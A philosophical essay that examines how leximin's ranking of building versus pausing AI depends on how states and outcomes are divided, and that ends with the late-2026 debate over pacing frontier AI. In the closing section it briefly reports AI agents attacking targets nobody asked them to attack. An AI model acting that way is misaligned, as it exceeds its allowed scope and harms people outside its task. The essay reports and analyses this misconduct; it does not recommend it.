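Leximin's ranking of Build and Pause depends on how the states are divided, so anyone who wants to use it must defend one division over the others. Decision theorists have proposed dividing states by the available options, by all possible options, or by the evidence. Others doubt that any single division is correct.

### Merging all duplicate states

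The simplest proposal is to merge all duplicate states before applying leximin. If Build and Pause are the only options, S2a and S2b are duplicates, so they merge back into S2 and Pause ranks above Build. Analysts who began with different splits end up with the same two columns.

The argument for merging is that a column matters only because of the outcomes the options have in it. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016), which studies a rule that compares worst outcomes and then best ones, considers someone who splits one state into two after thinking of a new parameter. It argues that her preferences should not change, and that a model of rational choice that allows them to change is "ill-defined".

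But whether two states are duplicates depends on which options are available. Suppose diplomats propose a verified pause, with monitoring that would catch the hidden laboratory late in its work. The laboratory would then release only a weaker AI, which would severely harm humanity but not wipe it out. The foreign government would refuse the monitoring, so the pause would not stop it.

| | S1 | S2a | S2b |
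|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pause | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified pause | 2 | 0 | 1 |

S2a and S2b are no longer duplicates, so the analyst cannot merge them. The sorted lists are (0, 1, 2) for the verified pause, (0, 1, 1) for Build and (0, 0, 2) for Pause. The verified pause ranks first, but adding it as an option has moved Build above Pause.

This matters if the verified pause, which the government would otherwise choose, could fall through. Suppose it needs the consent of other countries, and the government wants to settle its second choice before the talks begin. While the verified pause is still available, the second choice is Build. If the talks collapse for reasons unrelated to S1, S2a or S2b, then S2a and S2b merge again and Pause ranks first.

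The defender has a better answer, which is that the government is choosing between plans. Each plan is to adopt the verified pause if the talks succeed, and either Build or Pause if they fail. If they fail, S2a and S2b are duplicates, since neither plan then includes any monitoring. That leaves five states:

| | Talks succeed, S1 | Talks succeed, S2a | Talks succeed, S2b | Talks fail, S1 | Talks fail, S2 |
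|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall back on Build | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fall back on Pause | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The sorted lists are (0, 0, 1, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 2, 2), so falling back on Pause ranks higher, which is also what the government would choose after the talks had failed. Describing options as complete plans removes this conflict. It does not help when the extra option is certain to be available, as in the case where adding the joint project with the foreign government moved Build above Pause.

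Another difficulty is that, in practice, an analyst who lists the available options honestly will rarely find that S2a and S2b are duplicates. Most governments could spy on one foreign government without learning anything about a hidden laboratory, and this option will usually lead to different outcomes in the two states.

### Listing every combination of outcomes

One can also construct the states from the options. In *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, Schipper (2016) argues that any decision problem with a single chooser can be written with states that describe the consequence of every action. In the fullest version, every combination of the options' outcomes is a state. This gives four states for Build and Pause, two of which are missing from the base table, and Pause still ranks higher.

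This removes the dependence on the available options. The verified pause has three possible levels, so adding it splits each of the four states into three. Build and Pause then reach each of their levels in three times as many states, so their ranking stays the same. Any other new option would also multiply both options' counts by a common factor.

However, the twelve states include some in which Pause holds and Pause with inspections ends in extinction. The government may know that these states are impossible, because inspections never make things worse. Including them also makes the two options tie, since each can lead to 0 or 2 and every combination appears once. If the analyst deletes the impossible states, the ranking can again depend on which options are available. For instance, keeping only S1, S2a and S2b puts Build above Pause again.

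### Dividing by every possible option

Gustafsson suggests treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible option, available or not, has different outcomes in them. The division then does not depend on how an analyst describes the world. It also stays the same when the available options change, which preserves independence from added options. If a verified pause is possible at all, S2a and S2b are different states even for a government that cannot adopt one.

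S1 must be divided too. Stockpiling vaccines might save humanity from an engineered disease but not from an AI that took control of weapons, so these are separate states. The hidden laboratory might be in one of two buildings, and raiding the first would help only if it were there, so these are also separate states. Gustafsson offers his proposal only as a suggestion and concedes that it would probably "explode the number of states", since for almost any split some possible act would have different outcomes in the two parts.

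Leximin would rank Build above Pause if S2 had more of these tiny parts than S1, and Pause above Build otherwise, but nobody could count them. There may also be infinitely many, and Schwarz doubts that Gustafsson's version of the Laplace rule is coherent in that case. Leximin has the same difficulty, because both sorted lists would begin with infinitely many 0s and the comparison would never reach the next level.

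Treating all infinite counts as equal and moving up to the next level would rank Pause above Build, but it would violate strong dominance, which was the main reason for tolerating a rule that counts states. Build and Pause would tie on extinction, and Pause would rank higher because it never leads to severe harm. But Pause would also tie with Pause with inspections, since both have infinitely many fatal states. Pause would rank above Pause with sanctions, because sanctions turn some fatal states into severe harm but still leave infinitely many fatal states.

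Another problem is deciding which options count as "possible". If any assignment of outcomes to states counts, as in Maskin's definition, then for any two states some option gives them different outcomes, so the principle never merges anything and the analyst gets back her original list. Schipper notes that these options include incoherent ones, which assign to a state an outcome inconsistent with that state's own description, such as saving humanity in a state where nothing can save it. The analyst could instead count only policies that some government could carry out. That would keep the list shorter, but she would have to decide how far-fetched a policy may be, and the ranking of Build and Pause could depend on her decision.

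### Dividing by the evidence

Schwarz thinks a test based on the work of the philosopher Roger White looks better. White proposed giving two propositions equal probability if and only if the evidence is neutral between them. He was not writing about decisions, so Schwarz adapts the idea to states of the kind David Lewis defined, dividing them until the evidence favours no part over any other.

The test works well in Schwarz's case of the 1,000 black ravens. Suppose the evidence supports "the next raven is black" a thousand times as strongly as "it is not". If "not black" is one state, the test requires dividing "black" into a thousand states, perhaps by the exact time when the bird appears. The bet on black then pays nothing in one state and the bet against it pays nothing in a thousand, so leximin favours the bet on black, which is the sensible choice.

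The test also stops analysts from changing the ranking by splitting a state of their choice. An expert who finds ten ways around a pause can list all ten as separate states, but if the evidence for S2 as a whole is no stronger than before, each has only a tenth of S2's support. S1 must then be divided into states with equally little support, so the ranking of Build and Pause does not change.

The test needs evidence, however. If the government knows nothing about rivals or about AI, its evidence is neutral between S1 and S2, and also among S1, S2a and S2b. Both lists pass, and they give opposite rankings. Norton raised the same difficulty about equal probabilities under complete ignorance. The proposal therefore picks out one list only for choosers who already know a good deal, and not for the less informed choosers leximin was supposed to help.

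A government that does have such evidence has probabilities. If *n* states are equally supported and a pause would be fatal in *k* of them, the natural estimate of the chance that a pause is fatal is *k*/*n*. Leximin is then being used to choose with known odds, so the objections that were weaker under ignorance, including the $10 bill in the street and the 100-state choice between A and B, apply in full.

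Equally supported states make it possible to measure the distances between levels that expected value requires. This answers an objection that someone might raise in defense of leximin, that the evidence does not supply those distances. One can ask the chooser how many of a hundred such states would have to be fatal before she preferred certain severe harm to a gamble that ended in little harm in all the others. Under leximin, her answer must be one. Most people would probably accept at least one fatal state, and their answer would indicate how bad they think severe harm is compared with extinction. Anyone who gives such an answer can calculate an expected value and has a reason to prefer it to leximin.

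### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage dealt with a similar problem in his theory of expected utility. According to Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Savage distinguished grand-world decisions, whose outcomes specify everything the agent cares about, from small-world decisions, which use coarser descriptions. He illustrated the contrast with the proverbs "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before you leap. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside small worlds.

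Real choices use small worlds, and the base table is a very small one. Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, describes a problem with deriving probabilities for a coarse list of states from preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms on a more detailed list. Savage discussed two ways to calculate these probabilities and admitted that they may give different results. He could settle the matter only by treating the probabilities from the grand world, the ultimately detailed description, as correct, and he admitted that this description was somewhat "tongue-in-cheek".

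The grand world is even less useful for leximin. The correct small table would need one column under each coarse state for every grand-world state it contains, which requires the same impossible count as Gustafsson's principle. There may also be no single most detailed description. Grüne-Yanoff cites the economist Michael Bacharach, who argued that some ways of seeing things cannot be combined. For example, a person can see the same marks as letters or as geometric shapes, but not both at once.

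Jeffrey's decision theory avoids the small-world problem. It calculates an option's value from the probabilities of its outcomes given that option. Dividing a state more finely does not change this value, because the state's probability is shared among its parts. Joyce, whom Grüne-Yanoff quotes, considers this one of the theory's main advantages over Savage's. Leximin does not weight states by probability, so each part of a split state counts as much as the whole did.

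Bradley instead asks which table is most useful. More detail can improve a decision, but it takes time and effort. A feature belongs in the table if the choice is sensitive to it and the agent can judge it. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should therefore consider rain but not dust storms on Mars. By this standard, a government choosing only between Build and Pause can treat S2 as one state, but should divide it once someone proposes a measure that would stop only one of the rivals.

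This is sensible advice about drawing up tables, but it cannot solve leximin's problem. Bradley measures relevance by how much the options' expected values change, and leximin uses no expected values. He also thinks that many tables are permissible, so he wants a decision theory whose solution does not depend on which table the agent uses, a requirement leximin does not meet.

The choice of table may still carry information. Grüne-Yanoff discusses an argument by the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie that people can reasonably respond differently to two logically equivalent descriptions, because a speaker's choice between them can reveal something. An adviser who lists two ways a pause could fail and only one way an AI built now could kill everyone may be showing that she thinks the pause is riskier. But she may have separated the two rivals only because different measures would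 stop them. The government would do better to ask her how likely each failure is than to infer it from the number of columns.

### Rewriting a decision problem

*Order-Independent Transformative Decision Rules* (Peterson and Hansson, 2005) defines a transformative decision rule as one that turns one description of a decision into another by altering the set of options or states, or the probabilities or values. Peterson's doctoral thesis, *Transformative Decision Rules Foundations and Applications*, gives several examples, including merging duplicate states, which Peterson credits to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, and the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities when the real ones are unknown.

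In *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, Peterson illustrates the difficulty with a photographer who hears that the actress Julia Roberts will appear in Paris, Los Angeles or New York. The photographer knows nothing about the probabilities and must decide whether to stay in America or fly to Paris.

| | Paris | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Fly to Paris | $5,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

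If he first gives each city a probability of 1/3 and then merges the two American cities, America has a probability of 2/3. Staying is worth about $6,667 on average and flying about $5,667, so he should stay. If he merges the cities first, each of the two states has a probability of 1/2. Staying is then worth $5,000 and flying $5,500, so he should fly. Peterson thinks it would beg the question to insist that one of these descriptions is better, and he calls them rival formalisations if they are equally reasonable.

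The order in which the rules are applied matters here because merging states changes their number, and the equal probabilities depend on that number. Peterson and Hansson call a set of rules order-independent if the order of application makes no difference, and they characterise such sets with a single axiom.

The order in which rules are applied can also change leximin's ranking, even though leximin uses no probabilities. Suppose a government has one rule for deleting any option that another available option dominates and one for merging duplicate states, and applies both to the table with Build, Pause and the joint project. If it deletes first, it removes the joint project, which Build dominates. S2a and S2b are then duplicates, so the government merges them, and leximin ranks Pause above Build. If it tries to merge first, it finds no duplicates. Deleting the joint project then leaves three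 columns, and leximin ranks Build above Pause.

The government can avoid this by repeating both steps until neither changes anything, which always leaves two columns. The joint project then no longer affects the ranking of Build and Pause. However, this method works only if some option dominates the added option. If the joint project led to little harm in S2b instead of severe harm, its row would be (0, 0, 2), and neither Build nor Pause would dominate it. S2 would stay divided, and Build would rank first.

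### The dispute over the photographer

In *Rival formalizations of a decision problem*, an online discussion of the photographer, several commenters deny that there is a paradox. One calls the example a sleight of hand, arguing that if the photographer thinks each city has a probability of 1/3, redrawing the table cannot give him a reason to change America's probability from 2/3 to 1/2. Another says that treating a set of states as equally probable adds information, and that what it adds depends on the set. On this view, the two descriptions are different problems, so it is no surprise that they have different solutions.

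The writer who started the discussion replies that this only repeats Peterson's point, since there are still several reasonable ways to complete the problem. Someone responds to the suggestion that three cities are more natural than two countries by asking what happens if we divide Paris into two districts.

A later commenter, Derek, argues that the photographer must merge states first. Peterson's rule is to add the probabilities of merged states if they are known, and probabilities assigned out of ignorance are not known. Derek concludes that the photographer should treat America as one state with a probability of 1/2 and fly to Paris. This follows the wording of the rule closely, but Derek does not explain why a 1/2 assigned out of ignorance is better than a 1/3 assigned the same way.

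The most useful comment compares staying with flying without choosing between the tables. If *P* is the probability that the actress goes to Paris, staying is worth 10,000 − 10,000*P* and flying is worth 6,000 − 1,000*P*, so staying is better if *P* is below 4/9.

The commenter gets 4/11 because of a sign error. With either figure, the photographer can ask how likely the actress is to go to Paris, given what he knows about her, instead of asking which table is correct.

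There is no comparable question to ask under leximin. In the photographer's table, leximin ranks flying above staying under either description, because the worst result of flying is $5,000 and the worst result of staying is nothing. But suppose pictures from Paris were worth $15,000 and a wasted flight earned nothing. The table would then have the same form as the one for Build and Pause, and leximin would rank flying higher with two states and staying higher with three. The ranking would depend on whether America is divided into more states than Paris, and no fact about the actress settles that.

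Peterson's thesis argues that in general no single representation of a decision problem is strictly better than all the others. If that is right, a government choosing between Build and Pause may have two equally good tables that lead leximin to opposite rankings. It could treat both choices as permissible, or rely only on the rankings that hold under every reasonable division. If all divisions are reasonable, these are the rankings of the protective criterion, which leaves Build and Pause unranked.

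### What happens to S2

The proposals treat the failed pause in the base table very differently:

| Proposal | Treatment of S2 | Ranking of Build and Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates for the available options | One state, until an option such as the verified pause divides it | Pause higher, then Build |
| List every combination of outcomes | Replaced by combinations, with as many fatal states for Build as for Pause | Pause higher |
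| Divide by every possible option | Countless states, as with S1 | Unknown |
| Divide by the evidence | As many states as its support requires | Build higher only if the evidence favours S2 over S1 |
| Treat the division as a modelling choice | One state or several, depending on the purpose | Either |

Of these proposals, only dividing states according to the evidence makes the ranking depend on how likely a rival is to evade a pause. A government that can judge that likelihood no longer needs leximin to compare Build with Pause. Under the other proposals, the ranking depends on the list of options, the list of outcomes, a count that nobody can make, or the analyst's purposes.

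## When two extinctions count as the same outcome

The two 0s in the base table stand for different events, and each way of dividing the states leaves both unchanged. If the government builds in S1, its own AI kills everyone. If it pauses in S2, a rival's AI kills everyone. Putting both outcomes at level 0 is a judgement about outcomes, and leximin's ranking depends on that judgement at least as much as on the list of states.

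### Three things "the same" can mean

Saying that the two extinctions are the same can mean three things. It can mean that "killed by our AI" and "killed by a rival's AI" describe one outcome (identity), or that they describe two outcomes, neither worse than the other (equal badness). It can also mean only that an option that could lead to either should have one entry for both on its list. Identity implies equal badness, because nothing is worse than itself, but equal badness does not imply identity. For example, two different ways of losing £10 can be equally bad.

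State-by-state leximin uses only the level that an option reaches in each state, so it matters only whether two extinctions are equally bad. Set-based leximin also depends on the number of entries, and in Pattanaik and Peleg's version two different but equally bad extinctions count as two.

Whether two extinctions count as one outcome or two matters only if a single option could lead to both, and no option in the base table could. The government might instead halt its companies but keep a secret military project running. This partial pause could end in extinction through the military's AI, extinction through a rival's AI, or survival with little harm. If the two extinctions count as one outcome, the partial pause's list is (0, 2), which ranks above Build's (0, 1). If they count as two, its list is (0, 0, 2), which ranks below Build's.

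### What a slight difference does

Now suppose one extinction is worse than the other. The extra level moves severe harm up to level 2 and little harm up to level 3.

| Judgement | Build in S1 and S2 | Pause in S1 and S2 | Higher-ranked option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | Depends on the count of states |
| Own AI's extinction worse | 0, 2 | 3, 1 | Pause, under every split |
| Rival's extinction worse | 1, 2 | 3, 0 | Build, under every split |

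If one extinction is even slightly worse than the other, the two options have different worst levels, so no split can change their ranking.

Consider a list of a thousand states in which the pause holds in one and a different rival evades it in each of the others. Build leads to extinction in one state and Pause in 999. If the extinctions are equally bad, leximin ranks Build higher. If the government thinks it very slightly worse to be killed by its own AI, leximin ranks Pause higher, even though Pause leads to extinction in 998 more states and the government hardly cares about the distinction.

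The opposite judgement can cost just as much. For someone who has ruled out S2, Pause ranks higher under every split if the extinctions are equally bad. If she thinks extinction through a rival's AI slightly worse, her table is this:

| | Both fatal | S1 | Both survivable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pause | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Leximin now ranks Build above Pause, because only Pause can lead to level 0. Yet Build kills everyone in every state where Pause does, and also in S1, and it does more harm than Pause in the remaining state.

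No government will ever choose directly between the two extinctions, so it can rank them only by imagining that choice. The philosopher James Dreier calls preferences between outcomes that nobody could choose between "non-practical". Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, grants that people have such preferences and can know something about them. One could ask officials whether, if extinction were certain, they would give up anything to have it come from one AI instead of the other. Many would probably not know how to answer, and under leximin the choice between Build and Pause can depend on their answer.

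### Broome's principle and Gustafsson's

Philosophers have discussed when two outcomes are the same mainly in response to counterexamples to transitivity. In one by John Broome, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He also prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle, but he does not seem irrational. The usual defence of transitivity is that staying at home is two outcomes, one cowardly and one not, and that Maurice ranks Rome and mountaineering between them.

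This defence can excuse anyone's preferences. In Filipović's example, Herb cares only about the return on his investment, but he hates Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes them when the alternative is Renault. If "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" counts as a separate outcome, Herb's circular preferences are acceptable too. To limit the defence, Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes count as the same unless they differ in a way that would make it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier.

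Gustafsson calls Broome's proposal the principle of individuation by justifiers. He offers a variation, the principle of individuation by rational indifference, on which two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He combines this principle with his proposal to divide states by every possible option.

If reason requires the government to be indifferent between the two extinctions, both principles treat them as one outcome, and the number of states decides between Build and Pause. If reason permits a preference, both principles treat them as separate outcomes. But that permission does not settle which extinction is worse, or whether this government thinks either is. If the government is permitted a preference but is indifferent, it still has two equally bad outcomes, so the number of states decides in that case as well. So neither principle determines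 which row of the table above applies without a further judgement about badness.

Broome's and Gustafsson's principles give different results if it is irrational to prefer either extinction and also irrational to be indifferent between them, perhaps because the considerations on each side are too unlike to weigh. Broome's principle then counts the extinctions as a single outcome, since no preference between them is rational. Gustafsson's counts them as distinct, which he regards as the main advantage of his version. If the extinctions are a single outcome, they have one level, and leximin compares Build with Pause by counting states. If they are distinct and cannot be ranked, they have no common scale of levels, and leximin cannot compare Build with Pause.

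Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, distinguishes two remedies in Broome's work. One is to treat outcomes that differ in no justifier as one outcome. The other is to keep them as two outcomes and require the chooser to be indifferent between them. Broome thought the remedies were essentially equivalent, which is true for transitivity and state-by-state leximin but not for set-based leximin. Under set-based leximin, the partial pause ranks above Build if the two extinctions count as one outcome, because its list then has a single 0, but below Build if they count as two outcomes with required indifference, because its list then has two 0s.

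### A preference that reason forbids

Suppose an official, out of national pride, would rather humanity be killed by her own country's AI than by another country's. Broome would probably say that pride is not a justifier, because it does not make one extinction better than the other. On that view the two extinctions are the same outcome, and the ranking depends on how many states end in extinction. The official will object that she does prefer one to the other.

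Wolfgang Schwarz in effect sides with the proud official. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, he considers someone who irrationally prefers one thing to another and would pay to get it. Under Broome's principle and Gustafsson's, her utilities cannot reflect this preference, so the theory has to say she chooses wrongly when she acts on it. Schwarz thinks it more accurate to say that she acts correctly on an irrational desire. He would put no substantial limits on how finely outcomes are described. By the same reasoning, the official ranks the rival's extinction at the bottom and leximin correctly tells her to build, though her pride is at fault.

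Schwarz's account better describes what someone's values commit her to. But a government seeking advice wants to know whether its values are reasonable before it acts on them. Bradley declines to answer this on principle, since his decision theory requires only that preferences be consistent. This is harmless for most decisions. Under leximin, however, a trivial preference about who kills everyone outranks every other consideration, so a theory that accepts such preferences without assessing them leaves open the most important question, whether they are reasonable.

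Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, favour another principle, with reservations, on which outcomes are different if and only if the agent actually has a preference between them. For anyone who can rank all outcomes, equally bad outcomes would then count as the same outcome, so set-based leximin could no longer list two equally bad extinctions separately. Baccelli and Mongin note that it is hard in practice to find out what distinctions an agent really draws. They also raise Dreier's objection to Broome, that a reason someone could have had for a preference does not excuse her if it wasn't her reason.

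### Who is responsible

The case for putting both extinctions at one level is that the same people die and the same future is lost, whichever laboratory built the AI. Anyone who judges an outcome only by what happens to people will see no reason to separate the two.

Responsibility is one reason to treat the two extinctions as different outcomes. Many people think killing is worse than failing to prevent a killing. A government that builds the fatal AI has killed everyone, while a government that pauses has failed to stop someone else from building it. If that makes extinction worse when the government's own AI causes it, leximin ranks Pause higher under every split.

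It is less clear that responsibility belongs in the outcome. Broome ties justifiers to what changes the goodness of an outcome, and the distinction between doing and allowing is often taken to be about what an agent may do, not about how good the result is. The case of Maurice gives some support to including responsibility, because Broome accepts cowardice as a justifier if staying at home really would be cowardly, and recklessness seems no less suitable. But a fact that makes an outcome worse for one government need not make it worse for another. The rival's government would rank extinction through the rival's own AI lowest, so two governments that agree on every fact would rank the two extinctions in opposite orders.

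Which of the two extinctions is worse is also open to dispute. A government that pauses while knowing that a reckless rival will carry on has helped cause what follows, and its citizens might blame it for more than failing to prevent it. If responsibility counts in one outcome, it should count in every outcome where it arises. Baccelli and Mongin make this point about a redescription of a famous choice between gambles, which adds regret to some outcomes but omits it from others where it would also arise. In the base table, Build also makes the government responsible for severe harm in S2, but counting this doesn't change the leximin ranking as long as severe harm still ranks above extinction.

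Someone who thinks killing is wrong in itself can express this more directly by adopting a rule against building anything that might kill everyone. The rule excludes Build without comparing extinctions. It is also more honest, because they don't have to pretend that being killed by a rival is a better fate.

### What could have happened instead

An extinction that the government could have avoided may seem worse than one that would have come anyway. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) argue in *Counterfactual Desirability* that what could have been often affects how good or bad an outcome is. For example, losing a risky job is worse for someone who could have had a safe one, and a patient's death for lack of a kidney is less bad if a fair lottery decided who received the only one available. They recognise an opposing intuition, which Broome shares, that events that never happen cannot affect the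 value of those that do.

Regret is a poor reason to apply their view to extinction, since nobody is left to feel it. But someone could hold that an avoidable loss is worse in itself, and worse still if the alternative was good. Extinction under Build in S1 would then be worse than extinction under Pause in S2, because pausing in S1 would have led to little harm, while building in S2 would have led to severe harm. Pause would therefore rank higher under every split.

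This way of ranking extinctions makes the levels depend on which options are available. Take the states S1, S2a and S2b, and let level 0 be extinction when some available option would have led to little harm. Level 1 is extinction when the best alternative was severe harm. Severe harm is at 2 and little harm at 3. With only Build and Pause available, the sorted lists are (0, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 3), so Pause ranks higher. Now add Pause with inspections, which would have led to little harm in S2a. The extinction that a plain pause leads to in S2a moves down to level 0:

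| | S1 | S2a | S2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pause | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Pause with inspections | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The lists for Build and Pause are now (0, 2, 2) and (0, 1, 3), so Build ranks above Pause. Adding the new option has reversed their order, which violates independence from added options. Build's severe harm in S2a is also slightly worse now, but it is still better than extinction. One could reply that the condition does not apply because the outcomes have changed, but then the condition would be as easy to evade as transitivity was for Herb.

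### How and when the end comes

How people die belongs in the outcome, because almost everyone would rather die quickly than slowly. But either AI might kill cruelly or gently, whoever built it, so each of the two states divides into a cruel and a gentle version. With cruel extinction at level 0, gentle extinction at 1, severe harm at 2 and little harm at 3, Build is (0, 1, 2, 2) and Pause is (0, 1, 3, 3), so Pause ranks higher. If an analyst then divides the cruel version of S2 in two, Pause has two 0s to Build's one, and Build ranks higher. Distinguishing cruel from gentle extinction has only changed which states leximin counts first.

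When extinction happens depends partly on who builds the AI. An AI built now could kill everyone soon, while a rival that has to evade a pause would probably take longer. If the extra years are worth anything, extinction through the government's own AI is worse, and Pause ranks higher under every split. Leximin counts any difference in value, however small, so someone who thinks the two extinctions are equally bad can't dismiss a few more years as negligible compared with the loss of the whole future.

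Treating close outcomes as ties does not help, because ties are transitive. If extinctions a month apart are equally bad, then so are extinctions two months apart, and repeating this step would make extinction next year as bad as extinction in ten thousand years. The government could instead group extinctions by period, such as by decade, but then two extinctions a day apart would fall on different levels if a new decade began between them. These boundaries would be as arbitrary as the division of states that made the count unreliable.

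### A successor civilisation

An AI that killed humanity might then build its own civilisation. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to every being with experiences may therefore think that extinction through AI differs greatly from extinction through an asteroid that destroys all complex life. On this view, human generations already replace one another, and preferring a human future to an equally happy one populated by AIs is prejudice in favour of one's own species.

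Others reply that nobody has shown that AIs would have experiences or care about anything worthwhile. Some add that they value the continuation of humanity for its own sake, without apology. Defenders of the successor point out that, given this ignorance, an AI civilisation could as easily be better than ours as worse.

If a successor matters, it belongs in the outcome, since it is part of what the world contains afterwards. It separates the two extinctions only if it depends on who built the AI. If a government were sure that its own AI would have better values, because its engineers are more careful than the rival's, then extinction by the rival's AI would be worse and leximin would favour Build under every split. But the comparison concerns S1, in which the government's AI has killed everyone. Whatever care its engineers took failed there, so there is little reason to trust the AI's values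 on anything else.

Without such confidence, the possibility of a good successor hardly helps either option. Someone using expected value could weight it by its probability. Leximin first compares the worst cases, which include extinction followed by nothing of value or by a successor civilisation full of suffering. If both AIs might bring about the same worst case, the options share their worst level, and their ranking depends on how many states each has at that level.

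People who care mainly about those alive today will treat the two extinctions alike in this respect, since a successor would not benefit the dead. People who value humanity's continuation above all will also treat them alike.

### When every outcome carries its cause

One could avoid choosing among these differences by including all of them in the outcomes. Schwarz mentions the view, popular in ethics, that an outcome is a complete world, made up of everything that would be the case if the option were chosen. On that view, "killed by our AI" and "killed by a rival's AI" are always different outcomes, and so are the extinctions in S2a and S2b.

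The worry that redescribing outcomes empties decision theory of content goes back to the first counterexamples to expected utility. One defence of the theory was to distinguish winning nothing with regret from winning nothing without it. Baccelli and Mongin quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's complaint that "no longer is zero the same as zero". They also quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who thought that without limits on redescription the theory becomes empty, both as a description of choice and as a guide to it.

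Broome and Filipović discuss this problem for transitivity, but it also affects the conditions on decisions under ignorance. Symmetry between two states applies only when one option's outcomes become the other's if those states are swapped. If every outcome includes its cause, no outcome occurs in two states, so the condition never applies. Invariance to splitting doesn't apply either, because S2a and S2b are no longer duplicates if being killed by a foreign government's AI and by a hidden laboratory's AI are different outcomes. Leximin then satisfies all five premises of Gustafsson's theorem. Yet if the extinctions are equally bad, dividing S2 still moves Build above Pause. This fits Baccelli and Mongin's objection that redescription often saves an axiom only by making it hold vacuously.

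An obvious repair is to restate both conditions in terms of equally bad outcomes. Symmetry then applies whenever the levels are swapped, and the theorem holds again. The repair fails only for someone who ranks every outcome in one state above or below every outcome in another, because the choices described in Gustafsson's proof do not exist for such a person. Gustafsson says in a note that his proof assumes they exist.

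Leximin works surprisingly well if outcomes in different states never count as equally bad. Two options can then share a level only within a single state, where they do not differ, so their worst levels in the states that discriminate between them are never the same. The protective criterion therefore ranks every pair of options that differ anywhere, and leximin agrees with it however the states are split into duplicates. But the ranking then depends on which option could lead to the worst extinction anyone has described. An analyst can reverse it without adding columns, by describing a slightly worse way for an AI to kill people and attaching it to the option she dislikes.

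Broome replies to the problem of emptiness that a difference in cause makes two outcomes distinct only if it is a justifier, meaning that it makes it rational to prefer one outcome to the other. If it is not rational to care which AI does the killing, the two extinctions are one outcome, which occurs in S1 under Build and in S2 under Pause, and symmetry applies. If it is rational to care, the outcomes differ and symmetry should not apply, since the chooser has a reason to treat the states differently. Broome thinks this refutes moderate Humeanism, the view that any preference is rational as long as it is consistent with the others. A moderate Humean cannot say that anyone must be indifferent between two outcomes, so she cannot rule out the redescriptions.

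Filipović finds this reply circular in hard cases. He imagines a Maurice who would feel silly turning down mountaineering and then watching a documentary about mountains at home. Whether the silliness is a justifier depends on whether it changes the value of staying at home. That is hard to judge without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally treat it as a difference. The same holds for the two extinctions. Broome's principle correctly identifies what has to be settled, but we need a separate ethical argument to settle the dispute over responsibility and successors. Filipović would give up fine distinctions between outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some domains. Symmetry could then be sound for money prizes but doubtful for human extinction.

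Mamou thinks decision theory should begin only once the description of the outcomes includes everything relevant to the agent. Filipović objects that this doesn't rule out Herb's case, because his odd feelings are relevant to him. Mamou's requirement does rule out a different abuse, in which someone sees a ranking they dislike and then finds a new distinction that reverses it. A government using leximin would do well to decide whether one extinction is worse than the other, and why, before it sees the table.

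## Dividing up the ways a pause could fail

The states in the example so far are invented. People who argue about pausing AI have published lists of what could go wrong, and an analyst who wants to apply leximin to the real choice has to turn those lists into columns.

### The debate in late 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The statement did not call for an immediate pause. One signatory commented that a bad implementation could make things worse.

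Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must start slowing down now because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. When world leaders at the UN made similar calls later that month, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed them on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical solutions.

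On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January. Amodei considers this a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop better ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg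 Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Others want more. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the safety standard that Anthropic holds up to its competitors "woefully inadequate". Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a public campaign led by online video creators, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian describe a pause of about ten years, during which manufacturers would make only chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. The think tank IFP takes a middle position, recommending that the US use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement.

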